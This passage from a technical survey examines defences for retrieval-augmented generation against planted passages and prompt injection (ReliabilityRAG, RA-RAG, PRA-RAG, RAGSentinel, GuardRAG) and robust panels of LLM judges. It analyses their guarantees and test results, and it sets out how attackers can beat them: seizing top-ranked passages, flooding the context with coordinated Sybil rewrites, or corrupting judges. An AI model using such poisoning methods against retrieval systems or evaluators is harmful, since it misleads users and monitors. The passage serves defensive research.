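The NLI model in the experiments scores about 91% on MNLI, a standard benchmark, and 70% on ANLI, a deliberately difficult one. Error rates of 9% and 30% would violate the conditions for every choice of μ, but benchmark error rates aren't the same quantities as ε₁ and ε₂. The benchmarks use three labels, and confusing "entailment" with "neutral" counts as an error there but adds no line to the graph. The benchmark sentences also differ from short answers to one question, and an attacker may find wordings that mislead the model more often than ANLI does. An operator would have to measure ε₁ and ε₂ on the deployed system's own answers.

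Even if the error rates are low enough, the proof gives only a weak guarantee for ten passages. One step shows that the chance of too many false contradictions among honest passages is at most e^(−μ(m − 1)/6). For μ = 0.25 and one fifth of the passages planted, this bound is 75% at k = 10 and 54% at k = 20.

Counting the cases directly gives a much better figure. Suppose ε₁ is 3% and ε₂ is 20%. Eight honest passages form 28 pairs, and the chance of more than two false contradictions among them is about 5%. With two or fewer, at least six honest passages remain compatible. A set that includes a planted passage then needs at least six members to be chosen, so the detector would have to miss five or more contradictions, and the chance of that is at most 3.6%. If errors are independent, a planted passage therefore enters the final set at most 9% of the time.

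Shen and colleagues also simulated 5,000 random graphs per setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. Planted passages almost never entered a largest set until they made up about three of ten passages or seven of twenty.

### Sampling from longer lists

Exhaustive search for the largest set among 20 passages checks 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, which takes milliseconds. For 50 passages, there are about 10¹⁵ subsets. Shen and colleagues cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that exact search must take exponential time in the worst case. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, so the argument no longer holds, although the problem is still NP-hard. Exhaustive search for up to 20 passages did not depend on the hypothesis.

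For longer lists, the system draws small random groups of passages and generates an answer from each group. In the tests, it drew 20 pairs from 50 passages, choosing the passage at rank i with probability proportional to 0.9^(i − 1). It then built the contradiction graph from the 20 answers.

If the planted passages have total weight η, a pair contains none of them with probability p = (1 − η)². With a perfect detector, the method works as long as most pairs contain no planted passages. If p is above 1/2, the chance that at least half of T pairs contain a planted passage is at most exp(−2T(p − 1/2)²). For η = 10% and 20 pairs, p is 81% and the bound is 2.1%.

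The weights make the breakdown point depend on where the planted passages rank.

| Planted ranks, of 50 | Share of passages | Total weight | Clean pairs expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10.1% | 80.9% |
| 1–3 | 6% | 27.2% | 52.9% |
| 1–4 | 8% | 34.6% | 42.8% |
| 13–50 | 76% | 27.9% | 52.0% |
| 12–50 | 78% | 31.0% | 47.6% |

An attacker needs four passages at the top of the ranking, or 39 at the bottom, to make clean pairs a minority. Three at the top already make the guarantee useless in practice, because the system would need more than 1,700 pairs to bring the bound down to 5%.

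### Attacks by rank and number

In the main experiments, one of ten passages contained a planted instruction. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results as percentages for the questions and as scores out of 100 for the biographies.

| Task | Defence | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | None | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 |
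| | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| NQ | None | 67 | 31 | 41 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 60 | 65 |
| Biographies | None | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced performance when there was no attack. Its largest advantage was on biographies, where the final model needs more than keywords. That test used only 50 biographies and short planted texts. Shen and colleagues also warn that NLI models trained on pairs of sentences may struggle to compare answers of several paragraphs.

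In *RADAR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested both defences with a larger model, DeepSeek, and planted instructions at several ranks at once. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate, both as percentages on RealtimeQA.

| Planted ranks | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two of 10 | 18 / 82 | 48 / 28 | 59 / 32 |
| Last two of 10 | 56 / 31 | 68 / 5 | 72 / 14 |
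| First three of 50 | 14 / 86 | 59 / 25 | 44 / 50 |
| Last three of 50 | 62 / 21 | 68 / 4 | 72 / 3 |

An attacker who controlled the three top-ranked passages, 6% of the context, got the targeted answer half the time against ReliabilityRAG, twice as often as against RobustRAG. Controlling the three lowest-ranked passages instead almost never worked. With ten passages, ReliabilityRAG gave more correct answers than RobustRAG but also more of the attacker's answers, because RobustRAG more often gave neither. RobustRAG may therefore be safer for a monitor that can refer doubtful cases to a person.

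ReliabilityRAG also withstood larger attacks when the attacker controlled the lowest-ranked passages. With instructions planted in the last four of ten passages, Mistral answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly using ReliabilityRAG, compared with about 26% using keyword voting.

### How the defence removes planted passages

With 50 passages and one planted at rank 1, the bound on failure for sampling is about 2%, but in tests with Mistral on RealtimeQA, the planted passage reached the final set for 61% of questions. The figure was 12% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. Pairs of irrelevant passages drop out when they yield "I don't know", which leaves the planted passage with a larger share of the remaining pairs. The NLI model can also miss contradictions. Attacks sometimes failed even when the planted passage reached the final set, and the attacker's answer appeared for only about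 22% of questions.

Shen and colleagues tried only one adaptive attack on the NLI model, and it had little effect on accuracy. The planted passage promoted an answer that named both the correct option and the false one, which the NLI model rarely classified as contradicting the correct answer alone. At rank 1, this raised the share of questions where the passage reached the final set to 72%, but accuracy didn't fall because the final model usually chose the option that the honest passages supported.

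In another test, the researchers reversed each of the NLI model's decisions with a fixed probability. At 50%, the lines in the contradiction graph are random. With the planted instruction at rank 10, Mistral still answered 51% of questions correctly, compared with 60% when the NLI model's decisions were left unchanged and 12% without a defence. Much of the protection against a single planted passage therefore comes from answering with fewer passages, whichever ones the system discards. Random removal would help less against several planted passages.

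Generating the separate answers takes nearly all the extra running time. On one A100 graphics processor with Mistral, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with ten passages, and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds when sampling from 50 passages. Chen and colleagues measured 21 seconds with ten DeepSeek answers and 43 seconds with 20, compared with two seconds for ordinary RAG. Their system took about two seconds per answer, so it probably produced the answers one after another, whereas Shen and colleagues ran them in batches.

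### When rank is a sign of reliability

Shen and colleagues trust high-ranked results because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. An attacker may be able to get a page into the top 50 for a popular query but not into first place, in which case favouring high ranks makes the attack harder.

In a collection searched by embedding similarity, rank measures only how well a passage matches the question, and Su and colleagues found that planted passages often rank first. A defence that gives more weight to high-ranked passages would then help the attacker, and a vote that ignores rank would be safer.

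In the ReliabilityRAG experiments, the researchers replaced Google's ranking with one from a model that scores relevance, because the search snippets were often cut short. They then placed the attack at whichever rank they wanted to test. The results show how the defence's performance depends on the attack's rank, but not how hard it is for an attacker to reach the top ranks.

Operators can use other signals instead, such as citation counts for academic papers or the author's seniority for company documents. They can also spread the weight more evenly. When Shen and colleagues made the weights decline linearly, the defence became slightly more robust to an attack at rank 1 and slightly less robust to attacks at ranks 25 and 50.

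### Weighting sources by their record

A system can also estimate the reliability of a source, such as a news site or a single social media account, from how often it has been right. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents RA-RAG, which searches each source separately, gets one answer from each, and takes a vote weighted by estimated reliability.

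RA-RAG estimates the weights without human fact-checkers. It starts with equal weights and answers test questions by vote. Each source's reliability ŵ is the share of its answers that matched the winning answers, not counting "I don't know". With N sources, the new weight is Nŵ − 1, and the process repeats until the weights stop changing. For nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1, while 0.1 gives −0.1. To save time, the system then uses only the four most reliable sources that contain relevant information.

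In one example, two of six sources dated a television series' return to November 2018, one dated it to November 2017, and three had no answer. An equal vote gives 2018, which is wrong. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two 2018 sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the 2017 source at 0.89. Their weights were therefore 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, and the weighted vote gave 2017.

Hwang and colleagues also tested nine sources, some of them adversarial. The adversarial sources were correct 10% of the time, and the others 90% of the time. The table shows percentage accuracy on NQ with Llama 3 8B.

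| Adversarial sources | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 of 9 | 50 | 69 | 72 |
| 5 of 9 | 41 | 56 | 67 |
| 7 of 9 | 29 | 33 | 56 |

RA-RAG seems to have a breakdown point above one half, but only because the adversaries didn't cooperate. Each one picked independently from nine false answers, so their votes were split while the honest sources agreed. If five of the nine sources always gave the same false answer, they would outvote the honest sources 5–4 in the first round on every test question. RA-RAG would then give them weights of 8 and the honest sources weights of −1, and further rounds would not change the result.

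For two politicians and a news account on X, the estimates came within eight percentage points of the share of claims that fact-checkers had found true. But Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a source's good record doesn't protect against its account being hacked. When the system consults four equally trusted sources, an attacker who takes over two can force a tie.

### One author posing as many

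Votes, contradiction graphs and source weights all treat agreement as evidence, which makes sense only if the passages come from different people. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* analyses the same problem in peer-to-peer networks, which protect a file by storing copies on several computers. If one attacker poses as several computers, that attacker may end up holding every copy.

According to Douceur's rule, a system that tolerates a share φ of false identities tolerates only a share φ/g of dishonest participants, where g is the number of identities each dishonest participant can present. If a vote tolerates false identities making up as much as half the voters, and each attacker can pose as five voters, then it tolerates attackers making up only a tenth of the participants. For retrieved passages, g is the number of passages one author can get into the context, and a language model can write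 them in seconds.

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) plants six passages per question in a ten-passage context. All six support the same false answer, but they share few words, so a filter for near-duplicates doesn't catch them. In 47% to 66% of responses, the model either abstained or gave an answer that was neither correct nor the attacker's. ReliabilityRAG's theorems don't protect against this attack. The six passages don't contradict one another, and at most four honest ones remain, so ReliabilityRAG would select the planted set even with a perfect contradiction detector.

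Honest passages can also repeat a single source. In Shen and colleagues' tests with several planted passages, part of the honest majority consisted of rewordings of a few original texts, much like the planted passages in a Sybil attack. Honest errors can form a majority too. Chen and colleagues' own defence, which also looks for the dominant consistent group, failed on a question about who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Many pages led the model to name only Maria Ressa, and that answer outweighed the correct one, which also named Dmitry Muratov.

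Letting established members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. Douceur proves that if a network accepts anyone for whom q members vouch, an attacker with q accepted identities can add as many more as they like. RA-RAG has a similar weakness, since sources gain weight by agreeing with one another. Douceur concludes that large networks need a trusted authority to certify identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half of 90 papers on the problem either proposed certification or offered no solution.

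For web pages, an operator could count one vote per domain name, using domain registration as a weak form of certification. An attacker would then have to register a new domain or compromise an existing one for each extra vote. But all the honest authors on Wikipedia would have to share a single vote.

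## PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel: finding the majority in embedding space

PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel, two defences from 2026, convert the retrieved passages into vectors and look for a majority that lie close together, much as a median does with numbers. Unlike RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, they don't need a separate answer from each passage. They work only if passages with nearby vectors agree about the facts.

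### PRA-RAG

Tan and colleagues use k = 8 passages and subsets of n = 3 by default. PRA-RAG has five steps:

1. The system retrieves k passages and forms every subset of n. Eight passages give 56 subsets of three.
2. It converts each passage into a vector and joins the vectors in each subset end to end.
3. Around each subset, it finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of all the subsets. The distance between two subsets is the angle between their joined vectors.
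4. It selects the subset with the smallest ball.
5. It averages the vectors of the selected passages, giving more weight to those similar to the question. The language model receives this average instead of the text.

For closed models such as GPT-5-mini, Llama 3 8B turns the average back into words.

The guarantee limits how far an attacker can move the selection. Planted passages can change only the subsets that contain them. R is the radius of a ball around the original selection that would still hold a majority of subsets if every changed subset left it. After the attack, this ball still holds more than half of the subsets, and so does the ball around the new selection. Two majorities must share a subset, so the distance between the two selections is at most the sum of the radii. If a ball could be centred anywhere, the second ball's radius would be at most R and the bound would be 2R.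 PRA-RAG tries only existing subsets as centres, which can double the second radius, so its bound is 3R.

### The subset majority

The ball of radius R exists only if more than half of the subsets contain no planted passage:

C(k − k', n) > ½ · C(k, n),

where C(k, n) is again the number of ways to choose n items from k. The table counts the clean subsets for ten passages.

| Subset size n | All subsets | Clean, k' = 1 | Clean, k' = 2 | Clean, k' = 3 | Clean, k' = 4 | Planted passages tolerated |
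|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 36 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 84 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 210 | 126 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 1 |

The guarantee covers two planted passages in ten with pairs, but only one with triples. In longer lists, the share of clean subsets of size n is about (1 − k'/k)^n, so the limit on planted passages approaches 29% for pairs and 21% for triples. RobustRAG loses protection in the same way when it reads passages in larger groups.

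With the default eight passages, one planted passage leaves 35 of 56 subsets clean, but two leave only 20, which is fewer than half. The guarantee therefore covers one planted passage in eight, or 12.5%. Tan and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 20% in their main tests, but 20% of eight is 1.6, which they round down to one.

Larger subsets tighten the bound when it applies. With 12 passages, one of them planted, the average bound for Mistral 7B on NQ fell from 1.16 radians at n = 3 to 0.90 at n = 5.

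The number of subsets grows from 56 with eight passages to 560 with 16, and Mistral's time per NQ question rose from 6 to 68 seconds. When there are more than 200 subsets, Tan and colleagues can examine a random sample of 200, which cut the 68 seconds to 11. But they prove only that the sampled radius is unlikely to exceed the true one. A certificate requires assurance that the sampled radius is not too small, because that would make the attacker look weaker than they are. In their tests, sampling typically changed the bounds by less than 3%.

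### What a bounded shift means for a verdict

Across six models, three datasets and four attacks, the average certified bounds ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or 48° to 134°. If all passage vectors have the same length and unrelated passages are at right angles, replacing one of three passages with an unrelated one turns the joined vector by 48°, and replacing two turns it by 70°. Under these assumptions, even the smallest average bound is wide enough for an attacker to replace one of the three selected passages, and Mistral's 70° bound on NQ under PoisonedRAG is wide enough to replace two.

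Much smaller shifts can reverse a passage's meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about grant funding whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98, an angle of about 11°.

Certifying a moderation label would also require proof that the model returns the same label for every input within the certified angle. Tan and colleagues don't prove this. Their bound also applies to the joined vectors, while the model reads a weighted average. They suggest that smaller bounds go with lower attack success, but this doesn't hold across models. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG never succeeded against Vicuna 7B, which had the largest bound (107°), but it succeeded on 9% of questions against Qwen3 8B, which had the smallest (54°).

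Tan and colleagues call the method's robustness "distribution-free" and write that certification holds even when clean and poisoned embeddings are very close. However, their appendix assumes that most clean subsets lie inside some ball and that every subset with a planted passage lies outside a larger one. They write that without this gap, no method based on geometric majorities can guarantee a clean selection.

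The limit on how far the selection can move requires only the subset majority, wherever the vectors lie. Keeping planted passages out of the selection also requires the gap. If a planted passage has almost the same vector as an honest one, PRA-RAG may select it, and the bound still holds because the selection barely moves.

### PRA-RAG in tests

PRA-RAG kept attack success at or below 9% in all the main tests, which included PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and an attack that tries to make the model refuse to answer. A variant gives the model the text of the three selected passages instead of their averaged vectors, so comparing the two separates the effect of selecting passages from the effect of averaging them. The table shows PoisonedRAG's success rate in percent with one planted passage in eight.

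| Model | Dataset | No defence | Selected text | Averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | NQ | 46 | 9 | 1 |
| | MS MARCO | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| | HotpotQA | 48 | 11 | 3 |
| Vicuna 7B | NQ | 45 | 4 | 1 |
| | MS MARCO | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| | HotpotQA | 43 | 13 | 0 |

As with ReliabilityRAG, some of the protection comes from reading fewer passages. Three passages chosen at random would include the planted one three times in eight. If the attack worked as often as before whenever the planted passage was included, its success rate against Mistral on NQ would fall from 46% to about 17%. Geometric selection did better, reducing it to 9%, and averaging stopped most of the remaining successful attacks.

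Mistral's clean accuracy fell by one point on NQ and MS MARCO and by six on HotpotQA, while Vicuna's fell by five to 14 points.

In another experiment, the attacker planted four of the 20 passages. Only 560 of the 1,140 possible subsets of three were then clean, just under half, and the clean share is smaller for larger subsets. The guarantee therefore didn't apply, yet the attack succeeded on at most 3% of questions. The low success rates show that PRA-RAG resists these particular attacks, but not that its guarantee is the reason. Tan and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to evade PRA-RAG.

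### RAGSentinel

Quan and colleagues designed RAGSentinel to remove planted passages before the main model reads anything. A second model, the surrogate encoder, does the filtering. For ten passages, it works like this:

1. The encoder reads the question alone, then the question with each passage. The passage's shift is the change it causes in the encoder's hidden state, the vector the encoder computes after reading the text.
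2. The system keeps only the dimensions that respond strongly to at least one passage. It also shortens unusually long shifts, using a limit equal to the median length plus the median absolute deviation.
3. It subtracts the average shift from every shift, to remove what the passages share because they are about the same topic.
4. It computes the geometric median of the results. Each passage's score combines its distance from this median with its average distance from its four nearest neighbours.
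5. It takes the fifth-lowest score as a radius, enlarges it by a factor of up to two, and discards passages beyond it. The radius grows more when the scores are close together. The main model reads the five lowest-scoring passages that remain.

The distances in step 4 are cosine distances, which are 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones.

### The separation assumption

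The theorem for RAGSentinel rests on three assumptions about the shifts after step 3:

- Honest majority: fewer than half of the passages are planted.
- Benign consensus: the honest shifts lie close together, and their average isn't close to zero.
- Separation: every planted shift is at least a cosine distance γ from every honest one.

The theorem also requires γ to exceed the largest cosine distance between two honest shifts, and it sets two further conditions:

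r₀ > Δ · k/(k − 2k') and G > D/(1 + σ).

Here r₀ is a lower bound on the length of the average honest shift, and Δ is the largest straight-line distance between two honest shifts. G is a lower bound on the gap between planted and honest scores, which grows with γ. D is an upper bound on the honest scores, and σ measures the spread of all the scores. If all the conditions hold, the main model reads exactly half of the passages, rounded up, and none of them is planted.

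Detection depends mostly on planted passages being separated from honest ones. An honest majority determines where the centre lies, but a planted passage can lie there too. If one of ten passages were planted and its shift fell in the middle of the honest group, it would get one of the best scores.

The consensus assumption also implicitly includes a form of separation, because step 3 subtracts the average shift. Suppose nine honest passages all have the shift (1, 0) and one planted passage has (0, 1). The average is (0.9, 0.1), so the honest shifts become (0.1, −0.1) and the planted one becomes (−0.9, 0.9). They now point in opposite directions, and the planted shift is nine times as long.

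When one passage in ten is planted, the average honest shift is always one ninth as long as the planted one. The condition on r₀ then requires the distance between any two honest shifts to be less than 9% of the planted shift's length. This limit shrinks as the planted passage moves closer to the honest group, and the guarantee soon stops holding.

Retrieved passages are rarely so uniform. In one of Quan and colleagues' examples, the question is at what age people can withdraw money from a US retirement account. The correct answer is 59½, and two planted passages give 45. One planted passage scored 1.84, while two honest passages scored 1.92 and 1.95. The honest pair were lists of questions without answers. The theorem's conditions would put every planted passage further out than every honest one, so they didn't hold here, although the filter still removed both planted passages. (Some other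 published scores reach 3.96, even though the formula can't give more than 2, so the code evidently uses a different scale.)

The score doesn't directly measure relevance either. For a question about which network broadcast a television episode, the passage closest to the consensus was about an educational video on teenage love.

Quan and colleagues acknowledge that a false passage need not satisfy the separation assumption. They present the theorem as describing when the method should work.

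### RAGSentinel under attack

The main tests used 100 questions from each of NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one planted passage in ten. The PoisonedRAG, prompt injection and Adversarial Decoding attacks succeeded on 24% to 65% of questions without a defence, and on 3% to 11% with RAGSentinel. Clean accuracy fell by at most 6 points for Mistral and Qwen 2.5, but by 7 to 15 points for Llama 3.1.

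Replacing the geometric median with the ordinary mean raised the average attack success rate on Mistral from 6% to 11%. The increase was limited partly because step 2 had already capped the length of each shift, so one planted passage couldn't move the mean arbitrarily far.

Protection weakened steadily as the number of planted passages rose. The table gives averages over the three datasets under PoisonedRAG, in percent.

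| Planted passages of 10 | Accuracy | Attack success | Attack success without step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 61 | 12 | 19 |
| 3 | 53 | 22 | 31 |
| 4 | 44 | 36 | 47 |

Honest passages outnumbered planted ones in every row, yet the attack succeeded on over a third of questions when four passages were planted. The separation assumption can fail for any number of planted passages, so one half is only an upper limit on the share of planted passages the theorem covers.

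Quan and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks. The attacker knew every step of the filter but couldn't query the defender's encoder, see the shifts it produced or learn which passages the filter removed. In each attack, the attacker chose the passage most likely to get past a particular step from 50 candidates. These attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions.

The attacker simulated the encoder with BGE-M3, RAGSentinel's default. If the defender also used the default in these tests, the attacker had in effect guessed the encoder correctly, which makes the result more impressive. But the attacker searched only among 50 ready-made passages, and each attack targeted only one step. Quan and colleagues leave open what an attacker could do with direct access to the encoder.

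### Must a false passage be an outlier?

Quan and colleagues argue in their introduction that a false claim leaves a geometric trace that rewording can't remove. *Focus On Facts* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, based on ordinary text embeddings. It compared original texts with faithful rewrites and with near-copies that contained altered facts. A standard embedding model gave the faithful rewrites an average similarity to the originals of 0.83, and the altered copies 0.99. The model placed the faithful version closer to the original in only 0.42% of cases, and training for factual accuracy raised this to 29%.

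*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) cites earlier arguments that cosine similarity can't express contradiction at all. These limitations matter most for PRA-RAG, which compares passage embeddings directly.

RAGSentinel may have an advantage because its encoder reads each passage together with the question. The encoder in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) also takes the question into account, but the paper reports that separating contradictory answers requires training it specifically for factual agreement. RAGSentinel uses its encoder without such training.

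However, vectors can contain information that similarity scores don't use. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text encoders from models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept moved its vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. RAGSentinel might pick up such a direction after subtracting the topic, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for every false claim.

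The planted passages in these tests may also stand out for reasons unrelated to falsehood. Jung and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG and their prompt-injection attack copy the target question into the planted text, while honest passages rarely contain it. A filter that only looked for the question's wording cut these attacks' success rate to below 12%. RAGSentinel's tests also used PoisonedRAG and prompt injection, so its encoder may have been reacting partly to the copied question.

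*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports an attack on a medical system that retrieves images and text. The poisoned images looked typical because they lay at the centres of dense clusters, and attack success stayed high against filters that look for outliers. A fluent false passage therefore doesn't have to be an outlier, although passages from current attacks often are.

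### When honest sources disagree

Suppose six of ten passages describe the phrase in a forum post as a friendly greeting, four describe it as an insult in another region, and none was planted. If the shifts within each group are identical, subtracting the average leaves the two groups' shifts pointing in opposite directions. The geometric median lies with the six, so the four are at the maximum distance from it, like the planted passage in the earlier example. RAGSentinel would discard all four, and the moderation model would read five passages that all describe the phrase as a friendly greeting.

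The filter has then removed one side of the disagreement before the model sees the passages, so a fact-checker could no longer return "conflicting evidence". An attacker can exploit this by replacing two of the six passages that describe the phrase as a greeting with planted ones that describe it as an insult. The four remaining greeting passages then become the outliers. The item's breakdown point is 2/10, the same as in a 6–4 vote, but an operator who counts votes can see that the result was close.

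Like AuthRank, a filter based on majority agreement can reject a genuine first report, such as news that a medicine has been withdrawn. Most questions in NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO have a single accepted answer, so the tests of PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel show little about how often this would happen.

Other defences, such as TrustRAG, treat close agreement among passages as suspicious. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined 900 sets of retrieved passages and found that planted passages were closer to one another than to honest ones in 896 of them. Their defence removes the cluster of three or more passages that best combines relevance to the question, size and tightness. This finding is compatible with the assumption behind RAGSentinel, since several planted passages can be close together and still far from the honest ones.

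GuardRAG assumes that the tighter group of passages is the planted one, so it doesn't need an honest majority and can choose between two groups of equal size. With five of ten passages planted, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against GuardRAG on at most 8% of questions for GPT-4o and Llama 2 13B. In the same tests, it succeeded against ReliabilityRAG on 30% to 48%.

Like TrustRAG, GuardRAG can fail when attackers spread their passages out or when honest sources agree closely. Jiao and colleagues tested an attacker who, unlike Quan and colleagues' attackers, could see feedback from the defence. This attacker chose five passages from only 15 candidates and succeeded on 23% of questions.

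In another test, with no attack, Jiao and colleagues added passages that expressed the correct answer in different words. GuardRAG discarded 36% of the honest passages, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on the original collection. Exact copies didn't cause this problem because the system removes near-duplicates first. The researchers leave distinguishing malicious coordination from honest agreement to future work.

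## Panels of language-model judges

An operator who doesn't trust one model's verdict can ask several models and combine their scores. The panel's breakdown point is then measured as a share of judges instead of a share of passages. Poisoned text, a refusal, or output that the software can't read can each cause a bad score.

Verga and colleagues introduced the Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL) in 2024. It averages the scores that several smaller models give the same response. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) reports that PoLL outperformed a single large judge on six datasets at about a seventh of the cost.

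### The bias of an average

Acharya and colleagues analyse PoLL with Huber's contamination model. Judge i gives a corrupted score with probability αᵢ. Otherwise it gives a competent score, which is correct on average. If y* is the true score and μᵢ is the judge's average corrupted score, the expected error of the panel's average is

bias = (1/N) · Σᵢ αᵢ (μᵢ − y*),

where N is the number of judges. The model sets no limit on μᵢ, so the bias can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one of five judges fails 10% of the time. To raise the expected average by 2 points, its corrupted scores must be 5 × 2/0.1 = 100 points too high on average. A larger panel would only require a larger number.

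Real scores are bounded, however, so a score on a scale from 0 to 10 cannot be 100 points too high. If the software clips every score to a scale from 0 to K, the bias is at most αK, where α is the judges' average failure rate. In the example, α is 2% and K is 10, so the bias is at most 0.2 points.

Even when scores are bounded, an error in one judge's score can flip a panel's verdict. Suppose five judges all give a response 7 out of 10 and the operator accepts anything that averages at least 6. If one judge's score drops to 0, the average falls to 5.6 and the response is rejected. The median stays at 7 until three judges' scores change.

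### RoPoLL

RoPoLL, which Acharya and colleagues proposed in June 2026, keeps the panel but replaces the average with the geometric median. The calculation starts from the average of the judges' scores, then repeatedly takes a weighted average in which each judge's weight is one divided by the distance between its scores and the current estimate, so judges far from the estimate have less influence.

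With the median's breakdown point of ⌈N/2⌉/N, a panel of three survives one corrupted judge, and a panel of five survives two.

The geometric median treats each judge's scores as a single point. Suppose the correct scores for accuracy and completeness are both 2.5 out of 5. Two honest judges give (2, 3) and (3, 2), and a corrupted one gives (5, 5).

| Rule | Combined scores | Distance from (2.5, 2.5) |
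|---|---|---|
| Average | (3.33, 3.33) | 1.18 |
| Separate median for each attribute | (3, 3) | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | (2.79, 2.79) | 0.41 |

### How large the error can be

Acharya and colleagues prove an upper bound on RoPoLL's error. Let σ measure the noise in competent scores, let d be the number of attributes, and choose a margin β between 0 and 1/2 − α. With probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2),

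error ≤ C · ρ, where C = (1 − a)/√(1 − 2a), a = α + β, and ρ = σ(C₁√d + √(log(2(1 − α)/β)/c)).

C₁ and c are fixed constants. The proof first shows that at least a fraction 1 − a of the judges probably lie within ρ of the truth. The geometric median must then lie within Cρ of the truth, wherever the other judges are. C is 1.03 at a = 0.2, 1.34 at 0.4 and 3.6 at 0.49, and it becomes infinite at 0.5.

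The guarantee is weak for small panels. With α = 10% and β = 0.3, it holds with probability at least 13% for three judges. Raising that bound to 95% with the same margin would take 67 judges.

They also prove a lower bound for every possible way of combining the scores. In the worst case, the expected error is at least

c′σ(√(d/N) + α/(1 − α)),

where c′ is another constant. The first term comes from ordinary noise and shrinks as the panel grows, but the second doesn't. To see why, suppose competent scores follow a normal distribution with σ = 1 and 10% of scores are corrupted. An adversary can then choose the corrupted scores so that true scores of 5.00 and 5.28 produce exactly the same overall distribution. No number of judges could tell the two apart.

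The upper bound allows an error that grows with √d even in large panels, while the contamination term in the lower bound doesn't depend on d. With five attributes, √d is only 2.2. Tukey's halfspace median would close the gap between the bounds but is much harder to compute. Acharya and colleagues describe the bounds as matching in the √(d/N) term, but their upper bound contains no term that shrinks with N.

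### Tests with corrupted scores

The experiments used 13 open-weight models with 4 to 675 billion parameters and three benchmarks: HelpSteer 2, HelpSteer 3 and UltraFeedback. For panels of three judges, the researchers replaced each judge's scores on each item with corrupted ones at rates of up to 50%. The table compares typical errors (root-mean-square errors, in points).

| Corrupted scores | Average (PoLL) against RoPoLL |
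|---|---|
| All zeros, as after unreadable output | Errors within 0.3 of each other |
| Mirror image of the correct scores | Errors within 0.3 of each other |
| Lowest or highest score at random for each attribute, 30% corrupted | About 1.45 against 1.18 |
| Heavy-tailed values, 40% corrupted | About 4,951 against 9.2 |
| Correct scores with moderate random noise | Average slightly better |

RoPoLL's error was about 19% lower with random extremes, a corruption called "cross-dimensional" because only the combination of scores looks odd. With heavy-tailed corruption, the two methods' errors differed by a factor of about 540, but neither method was usable. HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, so an error of 9.2 is impossible for scores that stay on that scale. Corrupting at least two of the three judges exceeds the geometric median's breakdown point, and this happens on 35% of items at a corruption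 rate of 40%.

Clipping the scores would remove most of this advantage. It would turn most of the heavy-tailed values into 4s and most of the rest into 0s, so the test would resemble the one with random extremes. The judges' actual scores on HelpSteer 2 ranged only from −1 to 4. Acharya and colleagues compared RoPoLL with the plain average and with separate medians, but not with an average of clipped scores.

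The failure observed in practice was unreadable output, which the software recorded as zeros. It affected 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, with a maximum of 33% for the smallest judge. RoPoLL helped little against these zeros, and an operator can simply discard unreadable output. But RoPoLL also did little harm without added corruption, when its error was typically about 1% higher than the average's and at most 6.4% higher.

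Under 30% random extremes, a three-judge RoPoLL panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18, compared with 1.55 for Mistral Large 3, a single judge with 675 billion. The plain average of the same panel also beat the large model, so part of the gain came from having three judges.

### A median of five judges

In No-Harm-Jury, five models score an AI system's answer to a medical question on a bounded scale, from 0 to 1, for each of seven kinds of harm, such as false information or loss of privacy. No-Harm-Jury takes the median score for each kind and labels the answer "critical" if any median reaches 0.4. It flagged 13.4% of answers to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 2.9% of answers about research abstracts. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had no doctors' labels, so these rates don't show how often the panel was right.

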